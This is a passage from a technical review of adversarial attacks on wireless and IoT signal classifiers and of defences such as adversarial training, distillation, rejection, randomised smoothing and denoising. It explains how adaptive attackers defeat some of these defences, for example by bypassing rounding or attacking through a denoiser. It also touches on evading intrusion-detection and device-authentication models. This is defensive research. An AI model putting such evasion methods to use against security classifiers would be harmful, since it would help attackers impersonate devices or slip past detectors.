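A receiver that normalises power divides the signal, the noise and the perturbation by the same number, so the PSR and PNR don't change. Suppose the signal has a power of 4 and an FGSM perturbation has a power of 0.04, for a PSR of −20 dB. If the two are uncorrelated, their combined power is 4.04. After normalisation the signal's power is about 0.99 and the perturbation's about 0.0099, so the PSR is still −20 dB. The change to each I or Q value halves, from about 0.14 to 0.07, as does the signal's amplitude.

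This is another reason to state perturbation budgets for radio attacks as power ratios, as *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* does. Knowing how a dataset is scaled can also help in interpreting older results. According to *SigNet* (2020), a study of modulation classifiers, the signals in RadioML 2016.10a already have unit energy. If Lin and colleagues used them as supplied, the ε of 0.001 that cut accuracy by 50% corresponds to a PSR of about −36 dB.

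Power normalisation completely removes a perturbation that only rescales the signal. If the attacker adds a copy of the signal at a tenth of its amplitude, the PSR is −20 dB, but the receiver scales the slightly stronger signal back. This protects only one of the 256 directions in a window of 128 I/Q pairs, and the attacker can use the other 255.

Other ways of scaling each signal separately can help an attacker. For its second dataset, *SigNet* maps the smallest and largest values in each I or Q channel to −1 and 1. If a channel already runs from −1 to 1 and the attacker raises one sample to 3, the scaler maps 3 to 1 and leaves −1 unchanged. This halves every difference between the other samples and moves a value of 0 to −0.5, so one spike of the kind JSMA produces alters almost the whole channel. With power normalisation, raising one value from 0 to 3 in a unit-power window of 128 I/Q pairs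 shrinks the other values by only about 3%.

When the scaler computes its constants from the input, an attack on the scaled values can also produce impossible signals. A standardised window always has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so changing one scaled value usually gives a window that the scaler cannot output. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, measured the effect on a network that reads sensor signals at the Large Hadron Collider. The network was 93.9% accurate on clean data, but a direct attack on its scaled input seemed to leave only 9.5% of test windows safe. When Fink and colleagues converted the samples back to sensor signals and checked them against the permitted perturbations, 76.7% of the windows were safe.

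Scaling wasn't the only cause of that gap, because the direct attack also changed padding and ignored the expected structure of the sensor noise. In a narrower test, Fink and colleagues kept the limits on padding and noise but held the mean and standard deviation at their clean values during the attack. In the attack's results, 77.7% of windows were safe, compared with 86.8% after the check. An attack on a radio classifier should likewise include the power calculation when it computes gradients.

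### Batch normalisation works inside the network

*Batch normalisation*, unlike input normalisation, standardises the outputs of a layer inside the network. It uses the mean and standard deviation of the current *batch*, the group of examples that the network processes together during training, then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. The network also keeps running averages of the means and standard deviations, and normally uses them after training, when it may have to classify one input at a time.

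In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) started from a 2019 finding by Galloway and colleagues that image classifiers resist attacks better without batch normalisation. They suspected that the cause was the stored averages, which come from clean images and may not suit adversarial ones. For example, if a unit outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four clean images, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24. If an attack raises every output by 2, normalising with these stored values leaves each standardised output 0.89 too high. Using the attacked batch's own mean of 7 removes the shift.

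Awais and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the stored values with values from the batch under attack, without retraining. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.02:

| Attack | Stored values | Values from the attacked batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| FGSM | 48.3% | 67.3% |
| BIM | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| PGD | 23.1% | 46.6% |

Accuracy under BIM also rose from 7.7% to 69.3% on handwritten digits and from 4.0% to 18.0% on ImageNet photographs. These results support the explanation, but Awais and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't a practical defence because it needs a large batch at prediction time. The method also benefited from having every image in the batch under attack. In a batch of mostly normal traffic, one adversarial flow would hardly change the mean. The test may also understate what an attacker could do, unless the attack accounted for the batch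 calculation. Awais and colleagues therefore proposed a replacement layer, RobustNorm, which they report is more accurate under attack than batch normalisation on several image datasets.

Later work on images mostly agrees that batch normalisation can reduce robustness. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) reports that earlier studies found it improves accuracy on clean images but lowers resistance to attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024), longer training made networks more robust only if they didn't use batch normalisation. *DisCoPatch* (2025) attributes batch normalisation's poor performance in adversarial settings to the different distributions of clean and adversarial samples, much as Awais and colleagues did.

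There is less evidence from network traffic, and it doesn't clearly support the same conclusion. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the fully connected network used batch normalisation and the LSTM didn't. The fully connected network did better at ε = 0.01, but the two were about equal at 0.1. They also differed in design, dropout and learning rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of batch normalisation.

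In 2019, Ibitoye and colleagues tested a self-normalising network, which controls its internal values with a response curve called SELU instead of batch normalisation. It resisted attacks better than their ReLU network. But in elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 experiments, ReLU networks were more robust than networks with ELU, the curve from which SELU is derived. These experiments used a different dataset and didn't test SELU itself, so they don't refute the earlier result, but they make it risky to assume that self-normalisation caused it.

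## Which other defences have been tested, and how well do they hold?

Researchers have retrained wireless and IoT classifiers on adversarial samples, made them reject doubtful inputs, taken votes over noisy copies of a signal, and cleaned signals before classifying them. Almost every study reports a large gain, but few test attackers who adapt to the defence. In the best-supported result, a small modulation classifier's accuracy under PGD attack was about 63% after a form of adversarial training and 37% without it.

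### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the perturbation to get past it. A defence that hasn't been tested against such attacks can look strong merely because it disrupts the attacker's calculation.

A receiver can round every I and Q value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the signal. A tiny change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the signal unchanged. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient, then add the perturbation to the real signal. With ε = 0.05, a value of 0.34 becomes 0.39, which rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3, while a value of 0.26 becomes 0.31 and still rounds to 0.3. If the values are spread evenly, half of them shift by 0.1 after rounding, so the average change is 0.05, the same as without rounding,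 and the network is as fragile as before.

Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Several signs point to it:

- An iterative attack does less damage than FGSM at the same budget.
- An attack does less damage with a large budget than with a small one, although every small perturbation also fits within the large budget.
- Perturbations from a surrogate do more damage than those computed on the defended network itself.
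- The classifier is more accurate on attacked inputs than on clean ones.

A badly chosen step size can produce some of these signs too. Either way, the attack hasn't found the worst case, so the measured accuracy is too high.

### Adversarial training

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, note that stronger attacks have often bypassed new defences, and that adversarial training is one of the few to withstand them. Its goal is to find the weights *w* that solve

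minimise over *w* the average of [ maximum of *L(x + r, y; w)* subject to ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst perturbation for the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting samples. Each change in the weights changes the worst perturbation, so training has to repeat the attack for every batch. With a three-step attack, this takes about four times as many backward passes as normal training.

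Replacing the inner maximum with a single FGSM step takes much less computation, but it can fail because training lowers the loss only at the one point that FGSM reaches. A network can achieve this by bending its loss surface. Such a bend defeated FGSM but not BIM in the earlier two-value example. Usama and colleagues' malware classifier fits this pattern, as it handled FGSM samples much better than BIM samples after retraining.

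The other failure is *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. In a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM adds a fixed pattern to every input of one class and subtracts the same pattern from every input of the other. A retrained network can learn to classify inputs by this pattern and ignore the signal.

This may have happened in Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*. Their networks read 32 I/Q pairs at a time to tell two LoRa devices apart and to distinguish real transmissions from imitations that the researchers generated. FGSM perturbations with half the signal's power (a PSR of −3 dB) made a convolutional network name the wrong device 98.7% of the time. After the network was trained on FGSM samples, this fell to 0.29%.

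This result is suspiciously good, because the retrained network got about 4% of clean signals wrong and so was more accurate under attack than without one. Label leaking would explain this, especially with only two labels and such a strong perturbation. Sagduyu and Erpek did not test any iterative attacks on the retrained networks, and they warn that the defence may not work against kinds of attack not used in the retraining.

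The effect on accuracy with clean signals varied. Accuracy in telling the devices apart rose from 90.6% to 96.0%, perhaps because the extra samples enlarged a small training set. In a network trained for both tasks at once, it fell from 94.8% to 89.4%.

### Estimating the strength of the attack

Zhang and colleagues retrained a modulation classifier on FGSM samples with a single budget, ε = 0.005. This helped against attacks with an ε of 0.001 or more, but it could make the network worse against much weaker ones.

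They therefore built a two-step scheme. An LSTM estimates whether the ε of a received signal is 0, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005, and the signal then goes to a classifier trained for that level. The estimate was exactly right 72% of the time and within one level about 97% of the time. At high SNRs, with ε = 0.005, the scheme raised accuracy from about 10% to about 60%. On clean signals it was somewhat less accurate than the original network, mainly at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB.

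An ε of 0.005 is a strong attack here because the signals in RadioML 2016.10a have very small values. Zhang and colleagues measured a PSR of −10 dB at an ε of about 0.002, so an ε of 0.005 corresponds to about −2 dB. Scaled the same way, the ε of 0.001 in Lin and colleagues' study would be about −16 dB, whereas assuming unit-energy signals gives −36 dB.

In the test, the attacker worked from the original, undefended network. An adaptive attacker would also target the LSTM, looking for a perturbation that makes a strong attack look like a clean signal and sends it to the wrong classifier. The scheme was also weaker against an attack it had not been trained on. With classifiers trained on FGSM samples, it improved accuracy under DeepFool by only 8%. Training them on DeepFool samples brought that accuracy to 57%.

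In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) address unfamiliar attacks more directly. They treat each kind of attack as a separate task and look for starting weights that can be adapted to any of them in a few training steps. For each attack, they train a copy of the network for a few steps on a small sample, then use its loss on other samples to improve the shared starting weights. After deployment, the receiver adapts to its surroundings using a few pilot signals whose modulation is known. An attacker might steer this adaptation by perturbing the pilots, so an adaptive test should include such an attack.

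### Distillation, and how attackers broke it

*Distillation* trains one network, the student, on the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Several of the researchers behind JSMA proposed it as a defence in 2015. During training, both networks divide their logits by a temperature *T*, such as 100, before the softmax. This makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme, which was meant to smooth the student's response. After training, the student runs at *T* = 1.

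That last step hides the gradient. To give one of two labels a probability of 0.99 at *T* = 100, the student needs a gap of about 460 between its logits. With the same gap at *T* = 1, the wrong label's probability rounds to zero and the gradient of the loss vanishes. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits instead, and it succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. Wiyatno and Xu's JSMA tests on very confident digit classifiers showed the same difference between using probabilities and using logits.

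Distillation still appears in IoT research. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues combined it with adversarial training to protect a network that identifies 45 Raspberry Pi computers running identical software. Instead of radio signals or traffic, the network reads timing measurements, such as the number of graphics-processor cycles that pass while the main processor performs a fixed task. It was 96% accurate on clean data. The attacks tried to make one device look like another, and these are the success rates for the four gradient sign attacks:

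| Attack | ε | No defence | Distilled | Adversarially trained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 30.6% | 27.3% | 27.0% | 15.6% |
| Momentum | 0.05 | 85.4% | 79.5% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| BIM | 0.5 | 88.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| PGD | 0.6 | 88.2% | 27.4% | 11.6% | 12.4% |

The defences cost about two percentage points of clean accuracy. JSMA failed even without a defence.

The distilled network shows one sign of masking. The momentum attack succeeded 79.5% of the time at ε = 0.05, while BIM succeeded only 30.2% of the time at ε = 0.5. Every perturbation from the momentum attack also fits within BIM's larger budget, so the best attack at ε = 0.5 must succeed at least 79.5% of the time, and the network is not robust even though distillation blocked most of BIM's attempts.

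Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues don't state whether they computed new perturbations for the defended networks. If they reused the old ones, they measured how well the attacks transfer from one network to another, and the momentum attack would probably do well because it was designed to transfer.

The paper's other measurements also give reason for caution about the combined defence. *Empirical robustness*, the average relative size of the FGSM perturbations that succeed, rose only from 0.0616 to 0.0639. *Loss sensitivity*, which measures the size of the gradient, rose from 5.14 to 6.78. By the paper's own definition a lower value is better, yet it presents this rise as an improvement. If the defence truly cut attack success from 88% to 12%, empirical robustness should have risen much more and loss sensitivity should have fallen substantially.

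Distillation added little to adversarial training. According to the paper, seven of the eight attacks that worked had their lowest success rate against the combination, but its table shows this for only four. Adversarial training alone did slightly better against BIM and PGD. Distilling the retrained network was also unstable and took several attempts.

### Passing robustness to a smaller network

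A more promising use of distillation is to transfer the benefits of adversarial training to a network small enough for a low-power device. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) worked with transformers in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*. These networks divide a signal into segments and calculate how much each segment should draw on the others. The resulting weights form an *attention map*.

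Adversarial training worked less well on the small transformer than on the large one:

| PNR of the PGD attack | Large transformer | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| −20 dB | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| −10 dB | 63.1% | 50.8% |

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network (about 231,000 weights) both to classify PGD samples correctly and to reproduce a large network's attention maps for those samples. The large network has about 802,000 weights.

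On RadioML signals with an SNR of 10 dB, the distilled network was 71.7% accurate under a one-step L2 attack at a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of −10 dB and about 63% accurate under PGD, matching the large network. A small transformer with normal training was about 55% and 37% accurate under the same two attacks. On simulated signals with Rayleigh fading, the distilled network's accuracy under PGD at a PNR of −20 dB was 39 percentage points higher than with normal training.

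The attacker in these tests had full access to the defended network. This makes the attack adaptive, because adversarial training adds no separate component to get around. The results also pass the simple checks for gradient masking, since PGD did more damage than the one-step attack, and perturbations transferred from another transformer did less damage than direct ones, leaving accuracy at 80%. But Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of PGD steps or any restarts, and the attack as printed in their paper starts from the clean signal. A stronger search might lower accuracy below 63%.

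### Rejecting doubtful signals

A classifier can also reject a signal instead of labelling it. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, added this option to the modulation network that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked. They fed the outputs of its last layer to a support vector machine, a classifier that here scores a signal by its similarity to stored training examples. The system rejects the signal if no modulation scores above a threshold.

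The idea is based on a measurement comparing an adversarial perturbation with random noise of the same strength. The change caused by the perturbation grows from layer to layer, and by the last layer it far exceeds the change caused by the noise.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the network to be less confident. They used *label smoothing*, which replaces the target of 1 for the correct modulation with about 0.91 and spreads the remaining 0.09 over the other ten, and they added random noise to the training signals. By their straight-line estimate, altering the label then took a 48% larger change per value, or 3.4 dB more power.

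They adapted the attack to the defence. The attacker computed gradients through the network and the support vector machine together, and a perturbation counted as successful only if the wrong label also scored above the threshold. These are some of the accuracies at an SNR of 10 dB, with averages calculated over the nine modulations in the published table:

| Modulation | Undefended, PNR −10 dB | Defended, PNR −10 dB | Undefended, PNR 0 dB | Defended, PNR 0 dB |
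|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 64-QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| Average of nine | 43% | 74% | 7% | 32% |

The defence clearly raised the power an attacker needs, but it gave QPSK and 8PSK almost no protection once the perturbation was as strong as the noise.

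The accuracy figures are also generous, because they count a rejected adversarial sample as correct. That is reasonable for an eavesdropper who only wants to avoid wasting effort on the wrong decoder. But a receiver that needs the label gains nothing from a rejection, so an attacker could disable it by causing repeated rejections. The threshold also rejects 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise have classified correctly.

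The adaptive attack took only one step, which is a weak test for this type of support vector machine because the gradient is nearly zero when a signal is far from all the stored examples. An iterative attack with several random starts might avoid these flat regions.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

*Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of a signal and takes the most common answer. Kim and colleagues applied it to the modulation network they had attacked through simulated channels, after retraining the network with noisy copies of each signal. With a noise standard deviation σ of 0.001 or 0.005, the retrained network was more accurate than the original at every PNR they tested. Larger values of σ reduced its accuracy.

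The classifier labels 20 noisy copies of each signal and compares the two most frequent labels with a statistical test. In one example, an attacker had made a 64-QAM signal look like 16-QAM. The classifier labelled 14 copies as 64-QAM and six as 16-QAM. If the two labels were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 11.5% of the time, which is too often for 95% confidence, so the classifier abstained. In another example, the attacker had made a 64-QAM signal look like 8PSK, and the classifier labelled all 20 copies as 64-QAM.

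The appeal of the method is a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack, including adaptive ones. If noisy copies get the leading label with a probability of at least *p*ₐ and any other label with a probability of at most *p*ᵦ, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ))

can change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.86) is about 1.08. The guarantee concerns stability and doesn't promise a correct answer. If the vote on the clean signal is wrong, a small perturbation can't change that either.

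Kim and colleagues don't report *R*, but it can be estimated. Even 20 unanimous votes show only that *p*ₐ is at least 0.86, with 95% confidence, which makes *R* about 0.0011 at σ = 0.001. The measurement of −10 dB at ε = 0.002 implies that a typical RadioML 2016.10a signal has a norm of about 0.1. The certificate therefore covers perturbations with a PSR up to about −39 dB, or a PNR of −29 dB at an SNR of 10 dB. An attack at a PNR of −10 dB is nearly 20 dB above that limit.

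Even with 10,000 unanimous votes, *R* would be only about three times as large, a gain of 10 dB. More noise increases *R* in direct proportion but makes the classifier less accurate. Zhang and colleagues object more broadly that a defender can rarely set a meaningful limit on a radio attacker's power. Beyond *R*, smoothing needs an adaptive test like any other defence, with gradients averaged over many noisy copies. Kim and colleagues describe no such test.

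### Cleaning the signal first

A denoiser is meant to remove the perturbation before the signal reaches the classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, in front of their modulation classifier. Accuracy at high SNRs reached 50% under FGSM with ε = 0.001, but fell to nearly 10% with larger perturbations.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a newer version that uses a technique from image generators. Liu, Wang and colleagues mix clean signals with random noise in varying proportions and train a transformer to recover the clean signal. The transformer also receives a number *t*, the clean signal's share of the mixture, which ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean signal. To clean a received signal, the defender picks a fixed *t* and runs the transformer once. A lower *t* removes more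 of the perturbation but also more of the signal.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 24 modulations at an SNR of 10 dB. Clean accuracy rose from 38% at *t* = 0.7 to 80% at *t* = 0.9. They chose 0.85 as a compromise:

| Attack | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| PGD | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| BIM | 40.3% | 35.4% |
| Momentum | 34.6% | 22.8% |
| AutoAttack | 46.7% | 37.8% |
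| DeepFool | 62.2% | 60.1% |

Under PGD, these accuracies were at least a fifth higher than those of an adversarially trained classifier, but under the momentum attack the advantage was as small as 4%. The denoiser took 1.2 GPU hours to train, compared with 14.7 for the classifier.

The paper describes no attack that computes gradients through the denoiser, and the results suggest that none was run. At *t* = 0.7, the system was 37.7% accurate on clean signals but 40.0% accurate under BIM with ε = 0.1. An attack that used gradients from the whole system would be unlikely to improve its accuracy. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes a stronger form of PGD, also reduced accuracy less than PGD did at the chosen setting. This can easily happen if all the attacks target only the classifier and the denoiser removes more of one perturbation than of another.

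The defence may have worked well against DeepFool because that attack stops just across the boundary between two labels, where even light cleaning can push the signal back.

The denoiser is a single pass through an ordinary network, so an adaptive attacker can treat it and the classifier as one longer network and run PGD on that. Until someone tests this, the 42% measures only how well the denoiser removes perturbations made for a different system.

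### Ensembles and simpler models

An *ensemble* combines several classifiers in the hope that one perturbation won't fool them all. Zhang and colleagues averaged the outputs of six networks, three that read I/Q samples and three that read the signal's frequency content. Under FGSM with ε = 0.001, the ensemble was nearly 50% accurate at high SNRs. Their two-step scheme exceeded 60% there, but the ensemble did better than the scheme between −10 and 5 dB. Earlier work reported much better results for such a combination, but it used four modulations rather than 11. The frequency networks were less accurate on the larger set, even without an attack.

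An attacker who knows all six networks can still compute the gradient of their averaged output, since it is the average of their gradients. Zhang and colleagues don't describe an attack by someone who knows every model in the ensemble. Neither does Alatawi, whose retrained group of LightGBM models produced the most impressive ensemble result for intrusion detectors.

In their 2026 experiments, elShehaby and Matrawy varied the network's depth and features to explore whether design choices alone could make a detector more robust. There is some theoretical reason to expect simpler models to do better. FGSM's estimated effect adds up over all the features, so cutting 30 equally influential features to ten would reduce it to a third. The benefit disappears if the network then relies three times as heavily on each remaining feature. Removing features that an attacker can't alter also doesn't help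 against attacks on real traffic.

A smaller network isn't always safer, though. After adversarial training, the small transformer was less accurate than the large one, and the gap grew from 7.5 to 12.3 percentage points as the attack became stronger. Simplicity may help a network that has no other defence, while adversarial training seems to benefit from extra capacity, but this is only a guess because the evidence comes from different data and designs. A defence that changes the network's design is also easy to test, because an ordinary white-box attack on the finished network is already adaptive.

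### The defences side by side

The gains below use different data, budgets and measures, so they don't rank the defences.

| Defence | Attacks faced | Gain | Cost in clean accuracy | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training plus distillation, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues | Eight targeted attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD | PGD success 88% → 12% | About 2 points | Not stated |
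| FGSM training for LoRa devices, Sagduyu and Erpek | FGSM, PSR −3 dB | Attack success 98.7% → 0.3% | From a gain of 5 points to a loss of 5 | No iterative attack |
| Two-step training, Zhang and colleagues | FGSM, DeepFool | Accuracy about 10% → 60% at ε = 0.005 | Small, larger at medium SNRs | No |
| Attention distillation, Zhang and colleagues | One-step L2, PGD, transfer | Accuracy under PGD 37% → 63% at PNR −10 dB | Not stated | Yes, with unknown number of steps |
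| Neural rejection, Zhang and colleagues | One-step L2 | Accuracy including rejections 43% → 74% at PNR −10 dB | Rejects 10% of correctly classified signals | Yes, but only one step |
| Randomised smoothing, Kim and colleagues | Perturbations over a range of PNRs | Higher accuracy at every PNR with little noise | None with little noise | No, but a guarantee for very faint perturbations |
| Denoising transformer, Liu and colleagues | PGD, BIM, AutoAttack and others | Accuracy under PGD at least a fifth higher than with adversarial training | 70% at the chosen setting, 80% with lighter cleaning | None described |
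| Six-network ensemble, Zhang and colleagues | FGSM | Nearly 50% accuracy at ε = 0.001 and high SNR | Weaker frequency networks | None described |
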